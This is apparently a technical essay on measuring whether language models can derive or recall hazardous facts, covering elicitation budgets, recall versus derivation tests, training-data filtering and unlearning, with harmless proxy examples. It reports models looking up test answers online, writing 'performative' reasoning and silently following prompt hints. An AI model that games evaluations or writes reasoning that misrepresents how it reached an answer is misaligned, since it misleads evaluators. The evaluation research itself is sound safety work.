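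The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on the first public draft until March 31, 2026. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has since built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's principles, which follow those in the NIST draft, are that results should be comparable, test conditions should reflect real use as far as practical, and costs should be controlled.

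NAAIMES advises that "evaluators should report reasoning effort settings alongside results". It also notes that the number of tries affects pass@k scores, and that models sometimes search online for the answers to a test. To prevent such searches, it recommends "disabling internet access where not essential", although AISI's protocol lists the internet among the useful tools. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator first decides whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with search.

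NAAIMES also warns against refining prompts on the questions used for the final result. This mistake is easy to make when there is only one target fact. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the model reaches the target may gradually write the derivation into the prompt. It is safer to refine prompts on harmless proxies with the same structure, then use the final version unchanged on the real target.

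### How generous the budget should be

The main argument for a generous budget, as for the closure standard, is that users may later find what a test missed. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities in models long after release. Computing also gets cheaper, so a student may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford this year. If the score is still rising when a test stops, it is only a lower bound, and a developer who treats it as an upper bound may release a model that can supply the fact.

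The opposing argument is that an unlimited budget leads back to the deductive closure, since every derivable fact would count given enough time and tries. Real evaluators stop well short of that, but they can still overestimate a model. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this happens when an evaluator wrongly treats a failure as spurious. An expert who knows the answer can often see a small correction that would have saved a failed derivation but that a user who doesn't know the answer would miss. The example protocol that METR (2024) published alongside its elicitation guidelines "attempts to avoid being overly conservative". NAAIMES likewise states that elicitation need not always aim for the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

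Defenders of generous budgets can reply that they want a large but finite limit. Fifty million tokens cost about $10, which almost anyone can afford, so a much smaller cap is hard to justify when estimating what misusers can do. A smaller cap may still be useful for other purposes. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests so that it can compare results. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't estimate how long a task the models can manage. Even with it, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite.

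Those who favour a tighter budget can answer that a misuser with $500 could run the model 50 times at AISI's average price but might have no way to tell which answer was right. They can also point out that nobody can test every method that might be discovered later. METR accepts this, and asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, but not to rule out a breakthrough by a team that tries a hundred strategies. It also asks them to declare that any safety margin they use allows for later improvements in elicitation.

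Much of this disagreement disappears if the evaluator treats computation and information separately. The evaluator can allow plenty of reasoning and many tries, since these are easy to obtain and don't by themselves contain the answer. Premises, hints and feedback on whether an answer is right can contain part of the answer, so the evaluator should include only what the likely misuser would have. A budget of 50 long tries with no outside checking is then a reasonable model of a persistent amateur. A specialist with a laboratory might have the same token budget, several more premises and a way to test the results.

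The evaluator still has to choose which misuser to consider, and readers who would have chosen a different one need to see the success rate at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, while results at low budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

A curve also helps the evaluator decide when to stop testing. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model complete new tasks. If the curve flattens at a budget well below what the likely misuser could afford, more computation of the same kind is unlikely to change the conclusion, although supplying a missing premise or a better tool still might.

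## Telling derivation from recall, guessing and leaked answers

Suppose a model with plenty of room to reason writes out both premises of the Tesla question and concludes that the answer is radon. It may have derived the answer, but it could also have produced the same text in other ways. It may have memorised the question, steps and answer from a web page about Greenblatt's example. It may have guessed the element and written steps to match. A hint or worked example in the prompt may have supplied the answer. With a more ordinary fact, such as where a band first played, the model may have already stored the answer but needed to write something before it could recall it.

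### Stored facts that are hard to reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish whether a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, from whether it can recall it. In their first example, they ask a model which band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk (Oasis). A model that answers wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may be unable to recall it from this question. Models can often name the club when asked about the band but not the reverse, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

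To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers take a Wikipedia passage that states the fact and cut it off just before the answer. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of the musicians who formed it, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In one version the model has to continue the text, and in the other a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence. The model isn't allowed to reason in writing in either version, since it might then infer the name. It answers each version eight times, and it counts as having stored the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right.

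To test knowledge, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two about the bassist and two about the band, each worded differently. To pass, the model must answer each one correctly more than half the time. It takes the test both with and without thinking, so each fact falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Test results | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B |
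|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Stored, and known without thinking | 61.6% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Stored, but known only with thinking | 21.5% | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Stored, but not known even with thinking | 12.2% | 19.0% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither stored nor known | 4.0% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Apparently not stored, but known with thinking | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

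The full study covered 13 models and 2,150 facts, with eight responses to every question. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking. GPT-5.2 had stored 92%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they apparently hadn't stored.

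The table shows that for every fact GPT-5 seemed to infer, there were about 27 that it had stored but could recall only by thinking. An evaluator who assumed that GPT-5 had derived every fact it got right only with thinking would therefore have been wrong about nearly all of them.

That ratio probably doesn't hold for hazardous facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a single sentence states and rejected any that a model could easily guess, so models had very little to derive. An evaluator who picks a target because it follows from known premises should expect more inference. The facts also all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, whereas a specialist fact may appear in only one or two papers.

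Results for obscure Wikipedia pages give some idea of what to expect from rarer facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the obscure ones. If hazardous facts behave like other obscure facts, the model will recall many of them only after writing for a while, which will make them look derived.

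The label "inference without encoding" is also uncertain. Calderon and colleagues note that their storage tests may have missed some stored facts and that the model may have made an educated guess. In their example of inference, a model recalls that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, so it names the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig. Other Manchester clubs would fit those facts too, so a model that reasoned this way would also need some luck to answer correctly.

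### Why thinking helps a model remember

It isn't obvious why a model should need to reason about a fact it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions that needed only one fact. Reasoning helped even when the models had up to 100 tries at each question, so it let them reach answers they rarely found through repeated tries without it. The researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones.

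The researchers tested two explanations on one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that reasoning helps partly as filler does, by giving the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Switching to reasoning mode might have helped by itself, so they also tried the sentence only once. This worked less well, which suggests that the extra length mattered. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and it never helped as much as real reasoning.

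The second explanation is that related facts help the model retrieve the right one, which the researchers call factual priming. They extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and deleted any statement that gave away the answer or just repeated the question. Then they switched reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

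In one question, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the list with the tenth king removed, but not when they gave it filler. A reader could easily mistake the list for a derivation, but the names of nine kings don't entail the name of the tenth, and the model was using the list to recall it.

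False facts in the reasoning had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact the model had mentioned was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions might have caused both the false facts and the wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. So when an error in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer, that doesn't prove the model was deriving the answer, because the error may have interfered with its recall.

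### Facts that never reach the answer

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce even after many tries. They put about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, to three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a proposed answer is right. They compared how well the probe and the model's own output probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe did better in every comparison, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model.

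For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count. The researchers use "hidden knowledge" to mean the difference between what the probe can find and what the model expresses.

A user couldn't have obtained these answers by asking, because someone had to supply them before the probe could identify them. Under the working definition, the models didn't possess these facts with a limit of 1,000 tries, though further training or a better prompt might still elicit some of them. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so the share may be quite different for current systems. Even so, given this result, an evaluator can't conclude from many failed attempts at recall that a model hasn't stored a fact, or therefore that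 a later success must be a derivation.

### Checking for leaks and guesses

The evaluator can start by checking everything the model received, including worked examples and search results, for the answer or a strong hint. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues in which models often based their answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning.

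Changing the suspected hint is a better test. If the prompt for the Tesla question says the answer is a noble gas, the evaluator can change this to "an alkali metal" and run the question again. A model that works from Tesla's age should still answer radon, perhaps adding that the hint is wrong. If it names an alkali metal, it was following the hint.

An evaluator can check for guessing by removing the information that identifies the subject of a question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* does this with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted in 1984. The researchers also ask the question with "the person" in place of her name. A model that still answers "United States" may just be guessing a likely host, so they exclude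 the question for that model.

With a small set of questions, an evaluator may not be able to afford to exclude any. The alternative is to keep them all and correct the average. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right when it has the premises and 15% when it doesn't. Let *d* be the share of questions that it answers by using the premises. It gets all of these right and also guesses 15% of the rest:

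0.60 = *d* + 0.15 × (1 − *d*)

Solving for *d* gives

*d* = (0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

Subtracting 15 from 60 gives 45%, which is too low because the model doesn't need to guess when it can work out the answer. The formula assumes that guessing succeeds as often on the questions the model can't work out as on the rest, which may not be true if those questions are harder. The estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 65% for 100 separate questions in each condition.

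What the 53% measures depends on how the evaluator removed the premises. If the evaluator only left them out of the prompt, a model that has stored the premises could still derive some answers, and one that has stored the answers could still recall them. The 15% then includes both kinds of answer, and the 53% measures what the supplied premises added. If the evaluator instead removed the subject, asking about "the age at which the inventor died", the model can do little except guess, so the 53% excludes guesses but still includes recalled answers.

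The same correction applies to multiple-choice tests. GPT-4's 82.2% on the WMDP biology questions becomes about 76% after allowing for random guesses among four options. But a model may be able to rule out some implausible options without knowing the subject. If GPT-4 scored 40% when shown only the options, the corrected figure would be about 70%.

### Ruling out stored answers

A model can't have memorised an answer that no one has written down, but it is hard to prove that no one has. The study that uses the Scarlett Johansson question searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. The Olympics question is only an illustration, since many pages mention both Johansson and the United States. On a comparison set built without these precautions, the models' ability to join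 facts without written reasoning seemed about three times as high.

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so a search of public collections can only suggest that an answer is new to a model. But OLMo 7B's developers released all of its training text in order. Researchers found 110 cases in which the model learned both facts needed to answer a question, probably wasn't guessing, and had never seen the subject and the answer together. It answered the question correctly at some point in only 13 of these cases. In 12 of the 13, it had learned both facts first, as one would expect if it was joining them.

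This filter is stricter than an evaluator usually needs. Some of the billions of documents surely mention both Nikola Tesla and radon, perhaps in a list of scientific topics, so the Tesla question would probably fail the filter even if none of those documents answered it. A hazardous target and its subject are also likely to appear together in many specialist texts. An evaluator who can search the training data could instead have experts check whether any passage that mentions both states the fact.

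Invented facts remove the need for a search. The evaluator can write in the prompt that a fictional inventor, Marta Velden, died at 71, and then ask which element has that atomic number. The model can't have learned the answer, lutetium, as a fact about Marta Velden. A correct answer shows that the model can combine a fact in the prompt with one it has stored, but not that it would have recalled the first fact from memory. Training the model on the invented fact would test that too, but a failure would be weak evidence because Balesni and colleagues' models had trouble with facts learned this way. Such training can also have side effects, such as causing the model to make more false statements.

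### Changing a premise

An altered premise keeps the real question but changes a fact that the answer depends on, for example, "Suppose Tesla had died at 87. Which element's atomic number would equal his age at death?" A model that works from the premise will answer francium, while one that repeats a stored answer will still say radon. The evaluator can also change an irrelevant fact, such as Tesla's birthplace, and check that the answer stays the same.

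If the model answers francium, it can carry out the derivation, but it may still have recalled radon when it answered the original question, just as people who remember that 12 × 12 = 144 can also work it out. If it answers radon, the evaluator should read the full response before calling this recall, because the model may have pointed out that Tesla really died at 86 and answered on that basis. In science, a single change can contradict so many other facts that even experts disagree about what would follow, so the test works best with premises that could easily have been different.

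The evaluator can also change the model's reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the written reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then checked the answers. In the Tesla case, the evaluator would replace 86 with 87 in the model's reasoning and let it continue. To show derivation, the answer has to change to francium, the element that the new premise implies, because false facts can also disrupt recall and lead to other wrong answers.

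A related test, described in *Position* (2026), starts from the model's explanation. Researchers identify the factors that the model presented as decisive in its reasoning, change the prompt accordingly, and see whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. This is useful when evaluators don't know which premises a model used, because they can test the ones its reasoning mentions.

### Whether to trust the written reasoning

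Most of these controls are needed because written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for such a record. The reasoning must be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer) and necessary (changing it changes the answer). Reasoning that leads to the right answer can still fail the necessity condition if the model took its answer directly from the prompt.

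In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when models settle on an answer. They stopped two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at many points during their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also used probes to predict the final answer from the models' internal activity, and asked another model whether the reasoning text so far showed what the answer would be.

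On MMLU-Redux, a general test that mostly requires recall, the forced answers and the probes were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. Much of the reasoning was therefore for show, which the researchers call "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three measures began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text improved differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text was a less reliable guide than DeepSeek-R1's to when the model had settled on an answer.

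Other evidence suggests that reliability depends on the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. *Lie to Me* reports a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the study tested only one kind of hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a preprint on 16 models, estimates the share of reasoning steps that the answer depended on. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the share was below 18%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was 74–88% on five of six tasks but only 24% on a test of medical questions. The medical result is worrying for anyone who evaluates biology, though it is a single result from a single preprint.

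A model that needs to reason before answering may not be deriving the answer, because it may also need to write before it can recall a stored fact. An evaluator who controls the model's reasoning can start by replacing it with filler of the same length. If the model still succeeds, it didn't need the content of the reasoning. If it fails, the evaluator can supply the true facts from the original reasoning, without the conclusion. Success then means that the facts helped, either as premises or as reminders, and changing one of them should show which role they played. Outside evaluators often can't edit a commercial model's reasoning, so they have to make these changes in the prompt.

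### Whether the difference matters

A person who wants a hazardous fact has no reason to care how the model arrived at it, and the working definition ignores the method too. An evaluator who only has to decide whether the current model can supply a fact still has to rule out leaks, because a real user wouldn't have the leaked answer. The evaluator also has to consider lucky guesses, because a user who can't check an answer can't rely on a guess. But separating recall from derivation takes time that specialists could spend testing more target facts.

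The distinction matters because evaluators also have to judge facts they haven't tested and models that don't exist yet. Two models might each produce 30 of 100 target facts. The first recalled all 30 from a handful of documents. The developer can leave those documents out of the next model's training data, and the result gives little reason to expect the model to produce facts that aren't in them. The second worked out its 30 from textbook knowledge. This is more worrying because it can probably work out others that nobody put on the list, and a successor that reasons better could work out more from the same textbooks.

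A similar problem arises in judging methods for removing knowledge from a model. If the model still answers correctly after the removal, the method may have left the fact in place, and a more thorough removal might help. Or the method may have removed the fact, and the model may have inferred it from others that the developer meant to keep, in which case removing the same fact more thoroughly would not help.

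A fact that one model derives may be one that the next model recalls, because developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. This makes it harder to predict how the next model will reach the fact, but it gives the developer no reason to expect that model to fail.

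## Models whose hazardous training text was removed

A developer may succeed in filtering a hazardous fact out of a model's training data, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the model can infer it from the remaining data.

If a developer deleted every mention of argon, element 18, from a model's training text, the model would still learn that chlorine is element 17 and potassium is element 19. It would also learn that helium, neon and krypton, which are in the same column of the periodic table as argon, are gases that hardly react with anything. It might well infer that element 18 is another such gas, though it couldn't infer the name "argon".

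This is the hardest case because the usual evidence loses most of its value. A low score on a recall test is normally some evidence that the model lacks a fact. Here the developer removed the text to lower that score, so a low score shows that the filter worked and almost nothing about whether the model can work the fact out. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the fact may have survived the removal, or the model may have worked it out, either during training or when the evaluator asked.

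### Facts a model infers during training

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, further training on documents that contained only distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Three accurate distances are enough to fix a point on a globe, so the documents together implied that City 50337 was Paris, although no single document did.

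The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in, and what people commonly ate there. The prompts contained no distances, and the model wrote no reasoning. It could identify the city as Paris, and it did consistently better than the baseline on the other questions.

This was one of five tasks:

| Task | What the training documents contained | What the model had to infer |
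|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from an unnamed city | Which city it was |
| Coins | Results of individual coin flips | Whether the coin was biased |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3*x* + 2 | The function |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of one of two functions, with no name for either | Which two functions were in use |
| Parity Learning | Logical constraints on some variables | The value of each variable |

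On the Functions task, the model could write the function as code, compute its inverse, and combine it with other functions. But it never learned some of the functions, and it did poorly on the Mixture task, though better than chance when it could choose from a list. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer something complicated. Models were also much better at predicting more data like their training data than at stating the information underlying it.

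In 2024, the researchers doubted that models could infer anything dangerous in this way, because the problems were so simple and the results so brittle. They expected the ability to improve with model size, and GPT-4 did beat GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that doubt still holds. Subramani's comparison suggests that newer models can combine more facts without writing out the steps, but they do so while answering a question, which is weak evidence about what they combine during training.

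The experiments also made the inference easier than a filtered dataset would. The model trained on document after document about the same hidden city. In a filtered dataset, hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of documents on other subjects, and few of the hints would share a label like "City 50337".

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that this isn't really reasoning. The commenter argued that GPT-3.5 already had the concept of subtracting 176 and could talk about it, so training on the inputs and outputs of a function *f* that subtracts 176 only had to strengthen the link between *f* and that concept. The model could then answer questions about *f* as it would about any subtraction. One of the researchers accepted this as a possible explanation, but pointed out that a model that learns to predict the data doesn't automatically become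 able to say what the function is. A later check in the same discussion supports that reply. Across models and functions, the correlation between being able to compute *f* on unfamiliar inputs and being able to define it was only about 0.16.

Whatever the process is called, the objection helps an evaluator judge which removed facts a model might still infer. The model already had a detailed concept of Paris, including its country and cuisine, and only the label was new. If the developer has removed a whole hazardous subject, the model may have no existing concept to match to the hints. It is more likely to infer a fact that simply combines familiar ideas, such as an unreactive gas with atomic number 18.

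The researchers also put the same documents in the prompt instead of training the models on them, and the models did substantially worse. Current models that can reason at length might do better. Even so, if a model is shown all the scattered evidence and answers wrongly, that doesn't rule out that another model could learn the fact by training on the evidence.

### What filtering removes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of three recent open experiments. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to the biology questions in WMDP from the data for the others. A program searched each document for about 6,000 specialist terms, and documents with two or more were either removed outright or passed to a small classifier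 for a further check. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. When tested this way, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

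They then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. In the accompanying post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers call this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. They hope that good data will be hard to get. They think anyone who can run 100 training steps can run 10,000 without much more difficulty, but good data can be expensive to make. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets.

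For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, which trains the model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text brought the hazardous knowledge back in that model but not in the filtered ones. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that the filtered models had never stored it.

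Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. This was a test of reading, since the abstract contained the answer. But a model could derive little, if anything, in a subject whose vocabulary it couldn't follow, and these models evidently could follow it. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, though no defence withstood further training combined with the abstracts. An evaluator should therefore test further training and information in the prompt together as well as separately.

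Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Hazardous material can take up only a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless page, and models can learn from passages that short. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short French passages in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

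Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their free answers to ordinary health questions were about ten times less correct. For example, one model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

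In one version, the model could still read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them. Rathi and Radford, citing Treutlein and colleagues, suspected that readable words would let a model form some idea of their meaning from context. When they later retrained both models on medical text, the one trained with placeholders needed over four times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model. That fits their suspicion, though it doesn't show what either model had inferred.

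Filters also misclassify documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. A filter that caught 98% of 10,000 hazardous documents would leave 200 in the dataset.

Shilov and colleagues tried to contain the effect of documents that a filter misses. They reserved a small part of a network for one subject, let documents labelled with that subject change only that part, and set its weights to zero after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject also changed mainly the reserved part. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.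 In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same general ability, but it needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training.

It isn't clear whether filtering gets easier or harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter. Rathi and Radford concede that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses, and their largest model was far too small to settle how scale affects filtering.

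None of the three main sets of experiments was designed to measure derivation:

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons topics | Recall, and reading from a supplied passage |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Prediction of medical text, exam questions and free answers |
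| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Prediction of text only |

Some of the medical exam questions describe a patient and may call for a little inference, but Rathi and Radford didn't score inference separately. The models were also too weak for a fair test of inference. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. If such a model fails to derive a fact, it may be because the model is poor at inference in general.

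Large developers also filter their training data. Rathi and Radford cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 account of Anthropic's work as further evidence that removing whole documents suppresses weapons-related capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mentioned filtering in their public documents didn't say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

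### Facts that return after unlearning

A developer who uses unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, a properly unlearned model should have no predictably different weights. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer:

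I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula requires that the weights left after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer.

Deeb and Roger apply this standard only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge, and that restriction matters a great deal here. If a hazardous fact follows from ordinary chemistry, a model that keeps the chemistry still has information about the answer, so it can't meet the standard however well the developer removes the fact itself.

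To test whether unlearning had removed facts or hidden them, the researchers used sets of facts that provide almost no information about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied an unlearning method to the whole set, retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the dates it was tested on, so any it recalled must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

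After retraining, the unlearned models recovered most of their accuracy on facts from their original training, reaching at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods when general performance stayed within 5% of its original level. For invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning, recovery was below 35% with two of the three methods, not far above what guessing among four options would produce. An evaluator who tests an unlearning method only on freshly taught facts may therefore think it works much better than it does.

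This result concerns whether the facts were still stored in the model. Because the facts were independent of one another, the experiment can't show whether a model would derive a fact that had actually been removed. Deeb and Roger note that it also can't test whether a skill has been removed. Failing to recover the facts wouldn't prove they were removed either, since an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different way.

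Wei and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the remaining facts do help. They scored each unlearning method by the fraction by which it reduced a judge's rating of the support for the target fact. If the rating fell from 5 to 2, for example, the score was (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. They calculated the score once from the target fact alone and again with the related facts that the model still held. In most cases the second score was at least 20% lower. For one method on a Llama model, the first score was 0.232 and the second was 0.102.

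In one case, the model had become uncertain that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. It still retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with a property company, Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge, a separate and stronger model, inferred the missing fact from these two. The inference was correct, but architects don't design every building their clients own, so a user with only those two facts would have had only a good guess. Because the judge made the inference, these experiments show what someone could infer from an unlearned model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not what the model could infer itself.

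A developer can also remove the supporting facts, as Wang, Niu and colleagues do with their cuts. A model can lose details about who owns an office building and remain useful, but it can't help with chemistry homework without the periodic table.

### Whether a capable enough model must rediscover the fact

Some people argue that removing hazardous text is bound to fail. The first discoverers of a hazardous fact worked it out from the ordinary science of their day, which filtering leaves in place. A model that reasons as well as those scientists should therefore be able to repeat their work, so removal only postpones the problem until such a model exists.

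The history of chemistry offers some support. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an undiscovered element below aluminium, with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Mendeleev got close by reasoning from what chemists already knew.

Argon, by contrast, had no column in Mendeleev's table. Lord Rayleigh came across it when he measured the density of nitrogen very carefully and found that nitrogen from the air was about half a percent heavier than nitrogen from chemical compounds. In 1894 he and William Ramsay traced the difference to an unknown gas. Even a brilliant chemist who had every chemistry book of 1890 but no way to make measurements would have had little reason to suspect that the gas existed. People who argue that removing hazardous text must fail treat this kind of discovery as pure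 reasoning, but much of the information came from the laboratory.

Experiments also let people correct mistakes one step at a time, which can take far fewer trials. Suppose a harmless recipe has five settings to get right, such as a temperature and a mixing time, with four plausible values for each. Someone who can test each setting separately needs at most 20 trials. Someone who can test only the finished product, and learns only whether it worked, may need 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024. A model with no laboratory has to pick one of those 1,024 combinations without testing any. Better reasoning can reduce the number to 32 by narrowing each setting to two values, but it can't always narrow each setting to one.

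However, a filtered model has advantages that the discoverers lacked. It learns from text written after the discovery, and later science tends to contain clues to the missing fact. Rayleigh needed a very good balance to suspect argon, but a model trained on modern chemistry with argon removed could infer it from the obvious gap between chlorine and potassium in the periodic table. The text may also still include other people's measurements. If the filter removed "argon" but left in the different densities of nitrogen from air and nitrogen from chemical compounds, the model would have Rayleigh's evidence without doing his experiment.

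The three models had mixed results when they tried to reinvent algorithms they had unlearned, which fits this account. Without a hint, they recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them.

So the argument holds only for some facts. A capable model will probably recover a fact that can be inferred from the remaining knowledge, and a model that reasons better will recover more of them. When the answer depends on a measurement missing from the data, more reasoning produces more candidate answers but no way to choose among them. A model could test the candidates if it had a laboratory, or a user who has one, but those resources should then be counted in the budget.

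Removing hazardous text may be worthwhile even if the model can rediscover the missing fact, because removal can make the fact harder to get. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools, and a safe that can be opened in an hour is still useful. A user can get a stored fact by asking one question. To get a derived one, the user may have to set up the problem, pay for long runs, and pick the right answer from several wrong ones. A user without training may be unable to set up the problem or pick the right answer, however much they spend.

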